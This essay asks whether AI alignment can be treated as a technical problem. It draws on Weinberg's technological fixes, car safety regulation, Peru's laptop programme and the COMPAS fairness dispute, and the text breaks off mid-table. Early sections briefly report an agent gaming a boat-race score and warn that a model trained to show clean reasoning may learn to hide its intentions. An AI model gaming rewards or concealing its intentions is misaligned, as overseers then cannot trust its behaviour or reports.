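# Whether calling AI alignment a technical problem helps or misleads

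## Technological fixes and the meaning of a technical problem

AI alignment is the task of getting an artificial intelligence (AI) system to act as some person or group intends or values. Researchers worried about very capable future systems began using the phrase around 2016, and people now apply it to chatbots, recommendation feeds and much else. Iason Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, a philosophical article from the AI company DeepMind, repeats a well-known example in which researchers trained an agent to maximise its score in CoastRunners, a boat-racing computer game. The agent went in circles, scoring highly but never finishing the race.

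Many researchers treat alignment as a technical problem, one that research and engineering on AI systems can solve. This framing is partly a claim about who has to act. If it is right, the people who design and train a system can solve the problem while users, buyers, legislators and rival companies go on behaving as they do now. Critics answer that much of alignment is a matter of incentives, law and politics, and that the technical framing hides this. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026), for instance, points out that the usual definition of alignment leaves open whose values a system should follow, and calls alignment "not merely a technical problem".

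People had this argument about social problems in general before they had it about AI. In *Can Technology Replace Social Engineering?*, the physicist Alvin Weinberg (1966) asked how far technology could replace law, education and persuasion in dealing with such problems, and the later debate produced some rough tests for when it can. To apply these tests to alignment, we need to know what the word means, and researchers use it in incompatible ways.

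### What researchers mean by alignment

Paul Christiano (2018) deliberately defines alignment narrowly in *Clarifying “AI Alignment”*. He calls an AI system A aligned with its operator H when "A is trying to do what H wants it to do". He compares A to a human assistant who tries as hard as possible to help but may misunderstand an instruction or fail to foresee a side effect. More knowledge would make the assistant better at the job but, on this definition, no more aligned. If A goes out to buy apples because it believes H likes them, when H in fact prefers oranges, Christiano counts the behaviour as aligned because A has the right aim and only its belief is wrong.

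He left so much out for practical reasons. A broader definition would include problems that he thought much less urgent and that would probably call for quite different techniques. He admitted that his definition was still "extremely imprecise". It is unclear what it means for a machine-learning system to try to do something, and the objective it was trained on does not settle the question. Evolution optimised humans for reproductive fitness, yet people plainly want other things. He found "what H wants" even harder to define, and he counted clarifying it as part of alignment. By the time he appeared on the podcast AXRP (2021), he was calling the narrow sense "intent alignment".

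The definition takes H as given, so a system that does its best for a swindler is aligned with the swindler. This makes it easy to call alignment a technical problem, because the definition excludes the questions of who H should be and what other people may demand of H.

Gabriel divides alignment into a technical part (how to encode values or principles in a system so that it reliably does what it should) and a normative part (which values or principles to encode, if any). He doubts what he calls the "simple thesis", that the technical part can be finished first and the values loaded afterwards. In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as it can. This resembles utilitarianism, the view that people should bring about the greatest total happiness. He suspects that it will be harder to make such a system respect rights, which forbid some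 acts however much good they would do. The choice of method may therefore make some values easier to encode than others.

Developers cannot avoid the choice by having a system learn from human examples, either, because they still have to decide whose examples to use and whether to leave out people who behave badly. Gabriel writes that here "we encounter limits to what can be done by technologists alone". This point applies to any method that learns from people, whereas his hedged point about rights rests on the training methods of 2020. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025) reports that most research has still gone to the technical half, and warns that the division is convenient for a single paper but obscures how the two halves interact.

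The disagreement is about more than values. In *Position*, a paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning, Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026) observe that anyone who talks about alignment has to say what they are aligning as well as what they are aligning it with. They find three main answers in the research literature.

| Meaning | What people want to align | With what | A system is misaligned when |
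|---|---|---|---|
| Task reliability | Behaviour that developers can measure locally | Developers' intentions | its outputs fall short of the most competent outputs possible |
| Social judiciousness | Systems in use, in realistic settings | Some outside standard of what is good | its outputs, in the setting where people use it, create or worsen bad social trends |
| Takeover avoidance | Whatever a future, very capable system optimises for | Targets that do not lead to a takeover | it optimises for undesirable effects in the real world |

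OpenAI's 2022 paper on InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, used "aligned" in the sense of task reliability, saying that language models that give untruthful, toxic or unhelpful answers "are not aligned with their users". A recommendation feed that maximises clicks, as its designers wished, is aligned in this sense. It may still fail on social judiciousness if it makes people addicted or sets them against each other. Christiano's usage does not fit a single category in the table. His usual example of failure, an AI that wants paperclips while humanity wants to flourish, belongs with takeover avoidance. But a chatbot that unintentionally makes up facts is misaligned by the standard of task reliability and may be aligned by his.

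Jha and colleagues argue that work towards one of these goals can set back another. If developers reduce how often language models make things up, they reduce misinformation, which helps social judiciousness. But they may also produce a more competent model that is better informed about its own situation, which gives anyone who fears a takeover reason to object unless other safeguards come with it. Similarly, if a developer trains a model until its written reasoning contains nothing objectionable, the outputs look right, but the model may have learned to hide its intentions.

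The paper leaves the size of these effects to future experiments, so the conflicts are plausible but not yet measured. Its point about wording does not depend on them. The European Union's AI Act refers to alignment with human intent and to technical tools for evaluating models, but does not distinguish between the three meanings. An auditor could spend the whole budget looking for demographic bias when the legislator feared models that copy themselves, or the reverse, and both would call the work an alignment audit.

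### Weinberg's technological fix

Weinberg ran Oak Ridge National Laboratory, a US government centre for nuclear research. The historian Sean Johnston (2018) dates the term "technological fix" to 1965 in *Alvin Weinberg and the Promotion of the Technological Fix*. By then the government had begun directing its scientists towards poverty, decaying cities and race relations, and Weinberg wanted laboratories like his own to take part.

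He started from the reasons why social problems are harder than technical ones. They are hard even to identify, because nobody can say when the air is clean enough or a city's transport convenient enough. More basically, a social problem exists because many people, each acting alone, behave in ways that society finds unacceptable, and whoever wants to solve it has to persuade them all to behave differently. People do not readily give up an immediate pleasure for a distant common good. Weinberg used "social engineering" for the business of getting them to do so, whether by law, education, morals or organisation. (The hacker's trick of the same name is something else.)

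A technical problem needs far fewer decisions than a social one. Weinberg wrote that once President Roosevelt had decided to go after atomic energy, mobilising the Manhattan Project was comparatively simple. So he asked how far one could get round social problems by turning them into technical ones. A technological fix, in his sense, either removes a social problem without requiring people to change their attitudes, or changes the problem so that it is easier to resolve.

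He remarked that a neat solution helps people notice a problem. He doubted that Americans would have worried so much about a future energy shortage without nuclear power on hand to end it. He seems to have meant this in technology's favour, but it also describes the risk that people with a tool will pick out the problem, or the part of a problem, that the tool fits.

His examples vary a good deal in quality. Mass production, he argued, had done more against poverty than the Marxist programme of abolishing profit could have done. The hydrogen bomb had done more for peace than religion, since it frightened leaders away from large-scale war without making anybody kinder. The intrauterine device, a contraceptive that a doctor fits once, asks a woman for one decision where the pill asks for one every day. Safer cars, an idea he took from the consumer campaigner Ralph Nader, would cut traffic deaths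 sooner than lessons in careful driving. Cheap computers could improve elementary teaching before anyone had improved the teachers. (Of those last two, the cars have borne him out far better.)

Weinberg's essay also mentions, as a "really fanciful" fix, giving every Black family in Watts, a district of Los Angeles, an air conditioner and free electricity, on the theory that hot weather brings on riots. Riots had broken out there in August 1965 after police treated a Black motorist harshly. Weinberg took the idea more seriously in private. Johnston found letters that Weinberg sent within a week of the riots to President Johnson's science adviser and to the chair of the commission investigating them. In one, he estimated the cost at $40 million for some 150,000 dwellings. Weinberg did say that the machines would only hold things steady until deeper social changes took effect. But he also told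 the adviser that personal discomfort was one of the roots of the trouble, and air conditioning would do nothing about policing, racism or poverty.

In 1975, the sociologists Eugene Burns and Kenneth Studer accepted safer cars and polio vaccine as sensible fixes because these suit values that people already hold. They thought poverty was much less tractable than Weinberg supposed. Weinberg treated social problems as the sum of many individuals' bad habits, which leaves out cases where people want different things or where some gain from an arrangement that hurts others.

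Weinberg himself conceded that technological fixes tend to be "incomplete and metastable", meaning that a disturbance can undo them, and that they tend to replace one social problem with another. His main example was the peace that rests on the hydrogen bomb, which he first proposed to strengthen with more technology, namely civil defence and cheap nuclear energy for poor countries. But he also granted his critics that putting a fix into effect takes social action, and that some problems eventually need a measure like the Supreme Court's decision on desegregation. He answered the question in his title by writing that "Technology will never replace social engineering", though it gives the social engineer more options and, above all, time. He closed by asking technologists and social engineers to cooperate.

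For one item on the list, desalination, Weinberg had "little doubt" that within ten to twenty years huge nuclear plants on dry coasts would produce both electricity and fresh water. He predicted that the water would eventually cost less than ten cents per thousand gallons, cheap enough for farming. The Johnson administration did not pursue his larger scheme based on this idea. The Soviet Union did build a large plant of this kind, at what is now Aktau in Kazakhstan, and started it in 1973. CEDEX's *Experience with nuclear desalination* lists its capacity as 120,000 cubic metres a day, compared with 1,000 to 6,500 for the installations at Japanese power stations.

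Nobody followed on that scale. The UN's nuclear agency, the IAEA, says reactor builders concentrated on electricity. One of its officials says in WaterTech Online's *Nuclear-Powered Desalination* that nuclear desalination of drinking water is neither widespread nor large in scale. The Aktau plant has closed. Reverse osmosis, which uses electric pumps to force water through a membrane and doesn't need a nearby reactor, grew from 10% of world desalination capacity in 1999 to 65% in 2016, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Desalination*. Foro Nuclear acknowledges in *Desalination with nuclear reactors generates drinking water* that most desalination plants run on fossil fuels.

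The forecast failed even though the reactors worked. The planner Richard Meier, who had promoted technological remedies for social problems before Weinberg did, objected in 1969 that earlier industrial complexes of this type had failed because of "people problems" such as laws, customs, education and management. Although Weinberg had hoped to get round politics, he came to think that nuclear energy did best in countries with an elitist political structure.

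Later critics were blunter about the whole approach. The historian Thomas Hughes concluded that "most technological fixes leave us in a fix". The writer Evgeny Morozov attacked the software version, which he called "solutionism". *The Technological Fix as Social Cure-All* (Johnston, 2018) describes solutionism as selling people an app instead of education, self-motivation or political action.

### When a fix is likely to work

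A verdict on technological fixes in general is not much help in judging a particular one. In December 2008 Daniel Sarewitz, a professor of science and society, and the economist Richard Nelson published a short article in *Nature* that tried to do better. Both ASU News' *Experts detail 'rules' of technological fixes*, an account from Sarewitz's university, and a blog post that borrows the article's title, *Three rules for technological fixes*, set out its three rules:

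1. The technology must itself contain most of the cause and effect that links the problem to its solution.
2. People must be able to judge the effects of the fix by fairly clear or uncontroversial criteria.
3. Research and development is most likely to be decisive when it improves a standardised technical core that people already have.

Sarewitz and Nelson developed the rules by contrasting vaccination with teaching children to read. A vaccine contains almost everything that matters for preventing the disease, so it works reliably even in what they call America's "notoriously dysfunctional" health care system. Its benefit is hard to dispute, and although people have opposed vaccines on moral and practical grounds from the beginning, they have not stopped the technology's long-term advance. The core technology is more than two centuries old and came from trial and folk wisdom, without basic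 science. It has given every later improvement something definite to build on.

Reading has also been researched extensively, but no method or theory has prevailed for long. Sarewitz and Nelson found no compelling evidence that teaching methods had become more effective, even over a century. Because no product can deliver what researchers learn about reading, it has to pass through teacher training, incentives, school organisation and public policy, each of which makes improvement harder. *The uneven evolution of human know how*, a set of slides on the same theme, adds that tight routines often hinder good work in fields like education, so standardising teaching would not solve the problem.

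Where a problem does not meet the rules, Sarewitz and Nelson accept that governments may still pay for research, but ask them to describe it honestly as a search for basic knowledge that may succeed in the long run but may well fail.

Almudi, Fatas-Villafranca and Sanchez-Choliz, in *A formal discussion of the Sarewitz-Nelson rules*, recommend the rules for screening out unpromising routes, but show that meeting them is neither necessary nor sufficient for technical progress. Alessandro Volta, for example, invented the electric battery with no theory to guide him and no standard core to improve. The rules also leave out cost. On climate change, they led Sarewitz and Nelson to favour research on machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air over research on low-carbon energy, which shows how strongly the rules lean towards devices that act on the problem directly.

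The rule about uncontroversial criteria is difficult to apply to alignment. Task reliability comes fairly close to meeting it, because developers can measure whether a model follows instructions. Social judiciousness depends on what is good for society, which people dispute. Almost everyone agrees on what a failure of takeover avoidance would look like, but Jha and colleagues note that researchers do not yet have generally superhuman systems to work on and have to study stand-ins, so it is unclear whether takeover avoidance meets the third rule. Calling alignment a technical problem may therefore be reasonable in one sense of "alignment" and misleading in another.

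A fix that passes the test still depends on things around it. A vaccine works in a child's body however badly the health system runs, but getting it there takes doctors, parents, school districts, insurers, manufacturers and regulators. Sarewitz and Nelson think these groups manage to coordinate because the benefit is so clear. Much of that work falls to institutions, which are lasting arrangements of rules, roles and enforcement. A court is an institution, and so is a company's procedure for releasing a new AI model. So for any technique that people have offered as an answer to a social problem, in AI or outside it, we need to find out what the technique did by itself and what it needed from institutions.

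## Safer cars and school laptops

Weinberg expected two of his technological fixes, safer cars and cheap classroom computers, to work without better drivers or better teachers. Governments have since tried both on a large scale, and researchers have measured the results. Cars became much safer, but when Peru gave laptops to rural schoolchildren, the children learned little from them beyond how to use those laptops.

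### Redesigning the car

In his 1965 book *Unsafe at Any Speed*, Ralph Nader attacked carmakers and road safety bodies, which often blamed crashes on drivers and prescribed better driving as the cure. He argued that drivers would keep making mistakes, and that engineers already knew how to stop many of those mistakes from killing anyone. Much of his case concerned what researchers called the second collision, when the people in a car hit the steering column, dashboard or windscreen an instant after the car hits something. The driver can do nothing at that point, but the manufacturer can design those parts of the car to cause less injury.

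Congress passed the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act the following year. The act let the federal government set safety standards for all new vehicles, and the first standards for passenger cars took effect on 1 January 1968. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) now writes them, and manufacturers must certify that their vehicles comply.

*Lives Saved by Vehicle Safety Technologies* (Kahane, 2015), a study for NHTSA, illustrates the combined effect of the main safety devices with a hypothetical 1,000 unbelted drivers who die in frontal crashes with other vehicles, all in cars with 1960 technology. A steering column that collapses and absorbs energy when the driver's chest hits it would have saved 12.1% of them, leaving 879 deaths. Lap-and-shoulder belts would have prevented 42% of those, leaving 510, and air bags 25.3% of the rest, leaving 381. Each percentage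 applies only to the deaths that the earlier devices did not prevent, so the combined reduction is 1 − (0.879 × 0.58 × 0.747), or about 62%.

These percentages come from 82 evaluations that NHTSA had published since 1975, most of which compare vehicles built just before a device came in with vehicles built just after. Kahane then ran the calculation backwards through the national record of fatal crashes. He took the deaths that had actually happened in modern vehicles, removed one device at a time on paper, and estimated how many more people would have died. For 1960 to 2012, he arrived at 613,501 lives saved. The table gives his figures for five of the devices in 2012. (The total doesn't depend on the order in which he removed them, but each device's share does.)

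| Device | How it works | What people in the car must do | Estimated lives saved in 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seat belts | Hold people in place and slow them down as the car crumples | Fasten them on every trip | 15,485 |
| Frontal air bags | Cushion the head and chest | Nothing, but children of 12 and under should ride in the back | 2,930 |
| Energy-absorbing steering columns | Give way under the driver's weight | Nothing | 2,407 |
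| Electronic stability control | Brakes single wheels or cuts engine power when the car is about to skid | Nothing | 1,362 |
| Stronger door locks and hinges | Keep doors shut, so that people stay inside | Shut the door | 1,127 |

Stability control is the only device in the table that prevents crashes. Its figure was bound to grow, because only about a fifth of the vehicles on the road had it in 2012.

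### What the standards forced

NHTSA's *50 Years of Vehicle Safety Standards Saved Hundreds of Thousands of Lives* puts the number of deaths prevented from 1968 to 2019 at more than 860,000, about 40,000 of them in 2019. *Historical Analysis of Costs and Benefits of FMVSS for Passenger Cars* (Simons, Blincoe and Kahane, 2024) reports what these federal standards (FMVSS) cost. By 2019, the average new passenger car carried 239 pounds of safety equipment, worth $2,428, beyond what every car had in 1965. Over the 52 years, the equipment and the extra fuel needed to carry it cost just over $1 trillion in 2019 dollars.

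The benefits come to $3.7 trillion if one counts only avoided economic losses, such as medical bills, lost work and damaged property. The figure rises to $17.3 trillion if one also puts a value on early death and lost quality of life, as US government practice requires. For 2019 alone, benefits were 5 times the costs on the narrow measure and 23 times on the broad one.

NHTSA's announcement credits all of this to its standards, but the $17.3 trillion includes benefits from equipment that manufacturers fitted voluntarily. Simons and colleagues attribute 56% of the costs and 63% of the net benefits to the standards, and the rest to voluntary action. Their totals imply benefits of about $14 for each dollar that manufacturers spent voluntarily and about $19 for each dollar that the standards made them spend. If regulators had mostly been forcing the industry to fit expensive equipment of little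 use, one would expect the voluntary spending to have produced more benefit per dollar.

The split is rougher than the percentages suggest. For each standard, Simons and colleagues take the share of cars that already had the feature in the last model year to go into production before NHTSA formally proposed the standard. If that share was 30%, they count 30% as voluntary in every later year and credit the standard with everything above that. This sensibly counts a carmaker's early move in anticipation of a rule as a response to the rule. But it also assumes that voluntary adoption would have stayed at 30% for decades without a rule. That is doubtful for air bags, because before a federal requirement covered all new cars and light trucks in 1998, manufacturers were steadily adding them to the models whose buyers would pay for them. The method could also give manufacturers too much credit,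 since some early voluntary equipment may have fallen short of the later standard.

Door locks show that the history is mixed. In the 1950s, engineers learned that doors often sprang open in crashes and people were thrown out. Manufacturers introduced better latches in 1955 and 1956. The industry's engineering society issued a standard in 1962 and nearly doubled the required strength in 1965. The government then adopted the industry's rules almost unchanged. Doors opened in 43% of recorded crashes involving cars built before 1956 and in 12% of those involving 1967 and 1968 models, so most of the improvement came before any federal standard was in force.

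### Belts that nobody wore

Seat belts account for over half of the lives saved in Kahane's 2012 estimate, and they are the only device in the table that people have to fasten. Some American cars had lap belts from 1956, and federal law required belts in new cars from 1968. Yet in early 1985, according to the US public health bulletin MMWR, only 15% of people in cars nationwide wore them.

The government had already tried to solve this with more technology. Under a federal rule, many cars of the 1974 model year had an interlock that kept the engine from starting until the people in front had buckled up. The interlock was a more purely technological fix than a belt law because it needed no police, but drivers hated it, and Congress abolished the requirement within the year.

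New York's law, the first in any state to require people to wear seat belts, took effect around the start of 1985. Observers in the state found 16% of people in front seats using belts or child seats in October 1984, 57% in April 1985 and 46% that September. Use had nearly tripled in a year with the same cars and belts. A first-year evaluation estimated that the law had saved 220 lives in the state.

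Other states followed, and by 1995 all but New Hampshire had some kind of belt law. National belt use rose from about 68% that year to about 92% in 2023. Kahane estimates that vehicle technology saved 4,835 lives in 1984 and 11,292 in 1988. This was the only abrupt change he found in half a century of data, and he attributes it to the new state laws, which got millions of people to use belts that had been in their cars for years.

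Deaths per mile among people in cars and light trucks fell by 81% between 1960 and 2012. Kahane attributes about half of the fall to vehicle technology and the rest to other factors, such as better roads, better emergency medicine and fewer young drivers. But he counts the rise in belt use as vehicle technology. Simons and colleagues also count the benefits of greater belt use this way, but leave out the cost of publicity campaigns for belts. In both studies, then, a large part of the benefit credited to safer vehicles came from what Weinberg called social engineering.

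How a state wrote its law probably mattered as well. A "primary" law lets the police stop a driver just for not wearing a belt, while a "secondary" law lets them issue a fine only if they have stopped the car for something else. *Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities* (Anderson, Liang and Sabia, 2022) compared states from 1983 to 2019 and found that primary laws cut deaths among people in vehicles by 5% to 9%. The estimates for secondary laws were smaller and changed with the statistical method. But when states that began with a secondary law later strengthened it, the main estimates show no clear further fall in deaths.

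### Whether safer cars make riskier drivers

In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman raised an objection that applies to safety devices in general. People drive fast or follow closely because they gain something by it, and the danger of a crash holds them back. If a regulation makes crashes less deadly, it lowers the price of driving dangerously, and drivers will do more of it. Peltzman (1975), in *Regulation of Automobile Safety*, found the evidence broadly consistent with some increase in risk-taking since regulation began. He also argued that the increase could wipe out the benefit, because pedestrians and others outside the car would die in place of the people whom the devices saved. (The same reasoning would apply to an AI company that responds to safer systems, its own or a rival's, by taking more risks.)

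Peltzman's conclusion drew criticism almost at once. *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"* (Robertson, 1977) contrasted it with studies that had found substantial reductions in deaths among people in vehicles. *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour* (Crandall and Graham, 1984) found some offsetting in national data over time, but the devices' engineering effect appeared to "swamp" it.

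Seat belt laws later gave researchers a better test, because states adopted them in different years. If belted drivers become reckless, deaths among pedestrians and cyclists should rise after a state passes a law. Cohen and Einav (2003), in *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior*, found no significant evidence of such a rise. Anderson and colleagues repeated the analysis with 22 more years of data and again found no clear rise. A few versions of their calculation do show one, mostly those that give more weight to populous states.

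Offsetting does occur in narrower settings. Econlib's *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't* mentions studies in which drivers with antilock brakes followed the car in front more closely. It also mentions a study of NASCAR racing in which compulsory head-and-neck restraints nearly eliminated serious driver injuries, while accidents per race increased. Perhaps people adjust most to devices whose help they can feel or have good reason to think about, whereas few drivers know what their steering column would do in a crash.

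The most serious recent challenge is to how researchers measure the benefits. Maheshri and Winston (2026), in *Methodological Shortcomings and Opportunities in Automobile Safety Research*, object that most studies of safety devices rely on crash tests or police records of crashes. Such records leave out the crashes that careful drivers avoided and any extra miles driven without a crash, so they cannot show whether a device changed the way people drive. They also cannot properly separate the effect of seat belts from the caution of the people who wear them. Studies of this type find that belts reduce deaths by 40% to 60%, while studies of statewide death rates, which cover all driving, find reductions nearer 10%.

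Part of this gap arises because a study of state laws measures what happens when more people buckle up, not how much a belt protects its wearer. If a belt cuts its wearer's risk of death by 45%, a law that raised belt use from 15% to 30% would reduce deaths overall by only about 7%, well within the range that Anderson and colleagues found. But by the same arithmetic, New York's rise from 16% to 46% should have cut deaths by nearly 15%. This suggests that the crash-based figures are too high, or that the laws mainly persuaded careful people who seldom crashed anyway. Cohen and Einav, who estimated the effect of belt use itself, also got a much smaller figure than NHTSA's.

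NHTSA's totals rest on crash-based estimates, so they may well be too high, but only a very large error would make the costs exceed the benefits. If the true benefits in 2019 were a quarter of the official figure, they would still be nearly six times the costs on the broad measure and slightly above them on the narrow one.

Maheshri and Winston also complain that the official accounts omit the inconvenience of wearing a seat belt. Nearly two-thirds of the public opposed compulsory belts in a 1984 Gallup poll, and many people evidently thought the inconvenience outweighed the protection. Maheshri and Winston conclude that the states acted too early, although they accept that the laws eventually proved effective. Better crash data could not settle how much weight to give to the annoyance of people who don't want protection.

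### A laptop for every child

One Laptop per Child began at the MIT Media Lab, which announced it in 2005. Its founders, led by Nicholas Negroponte, drew on the educational theorist Seymour Papert, who held that children learn best by exploring and making things. On this view, a child with a suitable computer could learn a great deal without waiting for better schools or teachers. The organisation therefore wanted every child to own a cheap, sturdy laptop and take it home. The plan was close to Weinberg's, but it relied on the child's curiosity instead of automated teaching.

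The "$100 laptop", called the XO, cost governments about $200 in the end. Programmes ran in some 40 countries, and Peru's was the largest, with 902,000 machines. Peru began in 2008 with its poorest regions and supplied solar panels to schools without electricity. Each laptop came with about 200 electronic books and 39 applications, including a word processor, a calculator, puzzles, music software and programming tools. There was generally no internet connection.

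Peru also allowed researchers to test the programme by drawing lots among 956 small rural primary schools to decide which would get laptops first. Any later difference between the two groups would then probably be due to the programme. A first evaluation, covering 318 of these schools after 15 months, found no effect on enrolment or on achievement in mathematics and language.

Defenders of the programme could reply that 15 months was too short. Teachers might need years to learn to use the machines, and a child who grew up with a computer might benefit only later. Cueto, Beuermann and colleagues (2024), in *Laptops in the Long-Run*, tested both possibilities in a separate set of 531 schools from the same lottery, 296 with the programme and 235 without. They used official records to follow the schools and their pupils until 2019, about ten years after the laptops arrived.

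Test scores did not improve. On the national second-grade exams from 2009 to 2016, the researchers could rule out any average gain larger than 0.05 standard deviations. The standard deviation measures how widely pupils' scores spread, and a gain of 0.05 would move a pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 52nd. There was also no trend over the eight years, as there should have been if teachers were gradually learning to use the laptops. Second-graders had owned a laptop for only two years when they took the exam, but eighth-graders who had attended the same primary schools also did no better.

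Each year, about 87% of pupils in the other schools moved up to the next grade, and the share in the laptop schools was one percentage point lower. *The Effects of the One Laptop per Child Program in Peru* (Cueto, Beuermann and colleagues, 2026), a later summary of the published results, also reports that the shares of pupils who finished primary school on time and who applied to university on time were each about two percentage points lower in the laptop schools. Both of these estimates are too imprecise to rule out no effect. The programme had no detectable effect on whether pupils eventually finished school or went to university.

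The gap in laptop access between the two groups narrowed over time. Starting in 2011, the government gave some laptops to the other schools too, and by 2019 those schools had about 0.4 per pupil. Meanwhile, the laptop schools had machines break or go missing. Both changes would tend to hide an effect, but the results are the same for the earlier years, when the gap was largest.

### Why the laptops did not help

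In 2013, the researchers surveyed teachers and pupils in 140 of the schools. The programme was supposed to include a 40-hour course for teachers. The share of teachers who had received training was 28% in the other schools and 35 percentage points higher in the laptop schools. Yet teachers in the laptop schools were not significantly more skilled with the XO, ordinary computers or the internet. They reported using computers in class for only 0.8 hours a week more than other teachers, who reported 3.7 hours. About half of the increase came in reading and writing classes.

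The pupils did learn to operate the XO, and their scores on a test of this skill rose by 0.41 standard deviations, a large effect. Their gain with ordinary computers was much smaller and statistically weak. Their skill at using the internet did not improve, nor did their scores on tests of abstract reasoning and mental speed.

Pupils used the laptops more for entertainment, an increase that Cueto and colleagues found mainly in poorer households. The delays in finishing primary school appeared mainly among children whose parents or guardians had little education. Games may have taken time away from homework, but the evidence for that is only suggestive.

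The researchers compare their results with a study of Peruvian primary schools that received internet connections. Scores there were 0.02 to 0.03 standard deviations higher after one year and 0.06 to 0.11 higher after five. The connections were not allocated by lottery, so the evidence is weaker, but it still suggests that schools can sometimes learn to use technology over time, which the XO schools did not do.

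Computers have also helped children learn when somebody planned the lessons. Cueto and colleagues cite trials of particular learning programs in India, China, Chile and El Salvador, among other places, that had better results than handing out laptops. The gains often came from after-school sessions that combined guided exercises with additional teaching time, so part of the benefit may have come from the extra time. Cueto and colleagues say much less is known about how to get similar gains from computers in ordinary lessons, where Peru's government expected its teachers to use them.

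### The three rules applied to both

Sarewitz and Nelson's first rule, that the technology should contain most of the cause and effect, separates the two cases most clearly. An energy-absorbing steering column fully meets this rule because everything it needs to work in a crash happens inside the car. A laptop contains books and programs, but a child's progress in mathematics also depends on what the teacher does with the class, which the laptops hardly changed.

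Seat belts fall in between, since they protect only people who fasten them. A law could supply that missing step because it is so simple. Every driver does the same thing, it takes a couple of seconds, and a police officer can check it through the window. In Peru, the missing part was a new way of teaching several grades in one room with a computer on every desk. No inspector could enforce that, and a 40-hour course did not produce it.

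The second rule, having clear criteria, does less to explain why safer cars worked and school laptops failed, because both had clear measures of success. The US government counts road deaths, and Peru had clear results on the laptops from its national exams. People can dispute whether exam scores are the right goal for a school, but the laptops would also have disappointed a government that mainly wanted children to know about computers, because little of the children's skill carried over to other machines.

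With clear criteria, people can find out that a fix has failed. In the 1980s, carmakers fitted more than 200,000 cars with windscreens that had a plastic inner layer to prevent cuts. Kahane describes how NHTSA used crash records from New York and Pennsylvania to check whether the layer worked. Among drivers in crashes, 4.38% had bleeding injuries in cars with the new windscreens, compared with 3.76% in similar cars with ordinary ones. The manufacturers had by then dropped the idea, largely because the plastic wore badly and was expensive to replace. But people can agree on what to count and still disagree about what caused it, as they have over how many lives seat belts save.

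The third rule requires a standardised technical core that research can improve. Carmakers had one. They could strengthen a latch or add a shoulder strap to a lap belt, then compare the new models with the old. The XO laptop was standardised too, but the teaching needed improving more than the laptop did, and rural teachers had no shared, proven method of teaching with computers for it to build on. The after-school programs come closer to meeting the rule because their software includes a sequence of exercises, although someone still has to keep the school open and supervise the extra hour.

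## Risk scores in American courts

Peru's laptops could do little for children unless teachers changed the way they taught. American courts had a similar problem when they tried to make bail and sentencing fairer with statistical risk scores, because a judge still has to decide what to do with a score. The use of these scores is probably the closest precedent in computing for the argument about alignment. Researchers first hoped the scores would make the courts fairer, and after an accusation of racial bias they looked for a mathematical way to fix the scores.

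### How a risk score works

Soon after an arrest, a judge decides whether the defendant can go home to await trial. The judge may demand money bail, a sum the defendant must put up to be released. Anyone who can't raise it stays in jail without a conviction. *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025), an article for the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, describes Keith White, whom police in Kentucky arrested in 2018 on drug, gun and traffic charges. He could not pay $7,500 and spent 83 days in jail before his trial. A defendant can lose a job after even a few days in jail, and people in jail are more likely to plead guilty.

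A risk score estimates how likely a defendant is to miss court or commit a new offence while free. Kentucky has used one since 1976. The version that took effect in March 2011 had twelve yes-or-no questions, and the total points placed the defendant in a risk band. Judges saw the band but not the points. A defendant accused of a new offence while another case was pending got 7 points. Past misdemeanour convictions, a history of drug or alcohol abuse, and the lack of a settled local address added 2 points each. Together these came to 13 points, the top of the "moderate" band. One more point, for a past felony conviction or for having no verified means of support, put the defendant in the "high risk" band.

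Dozens of jurisdictions now use the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which the philanthropic foundation Arnold Ventures funded. According to the UNM Institute for Social Research's *Statewide Validation of the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) in New Mexico*, the PSA's developers worked from about 750,000 cases in 300 jurisdictions. The PSA uses the defendant's age and eight facts about criminal history to produce a score from 1 to 6 for the risk of missing court, another for the risk of new crime, and a warning flag for violence. It calculates these the same way everywhere, but each jurisdiction writes its own rules for turning them into a recommendation to the judge.

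### The dispute over COMPAS

COMPAS is a commercial tool that rates defendants' risk of reoffending from 1 to 10. In May 2016 *Machine Bias*, an investigation by the non-profit newsroom ProPublica, called it biased against black people. The reporters had obtained the scores of thousands of defendants in Broward County, Florida, and checked who was arrested again within two years. They found that about 60% of those with a higher-risk rating were, among both black and white defendants. But black defendants were twice as likely to get a higher-risk rating and then not reoffend, while white defendants were twice as likely to face new charges after a lower-risk rating.

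The vendor, Northpointe (now equivant), replied that it "unequivocally rejects" the charge of racial bias. Its *Response to ProPublica* argues that a given rating was equally predictive for both races. In an independent reanalysis of the data, Flores, Lowenkamp and Bechtel also found no evidence that the predictions were biased by race. Corbett-Davies et al. (2016), who reanalysed about 5,000 of the Broward cases, pointed out that race is not among the inputs. They found that the scores predicted reoffending: 81% of people with the highest score reoffended, compared with 22% of those with the lowest.

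Both sides had the arithmetic right. ProPublica calculated how many of the people who did not reoffend had been labeled higher-risk, while Northpointe calculated how many of the people labeled higher-risk reoffended.

### Why the two measures conflict

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that a score can rarely satisfy both parties. The proof needs four quantities, each measured separately for each racial group:

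- **p**, the base rate: the share of the group who reoffend.
- **PPV**, positive predictive value or precision: the share of people labelled high risk who reoffend.
- **FNR**, the false negative rate or miss rate: the share of reoffenders whom the tool labels low risk.
- **FPR**, the false positive rate: the share of people who do not reoffend but whom the tool labels high risk.

Take a group of N people. Of these, pN reoffend, and the tool correctly labels pN × (1 − FNR) of them high risk. For every correct high-risk label there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones, so multiplying by this fraction gives the number of wrong labels. Dividing by (1 − p)N, the number of people who do not reoffend, gives the false positive rate:

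FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

If a tool has the same precision (the share of people it flags who reoffend) and the same miss rate (the share of reoffenders it fails to flag) in two groups with different reoffending rates, its false positive rates have to differ. Suppose each group has 1,000 people, half of group A and 30% of group B reoffend, and the tool has a precision of 70% and a miss rate of 30% in both.

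| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffend | 500 | 300 |
| Reoffend and have a high-risk label | 350 | 210 |
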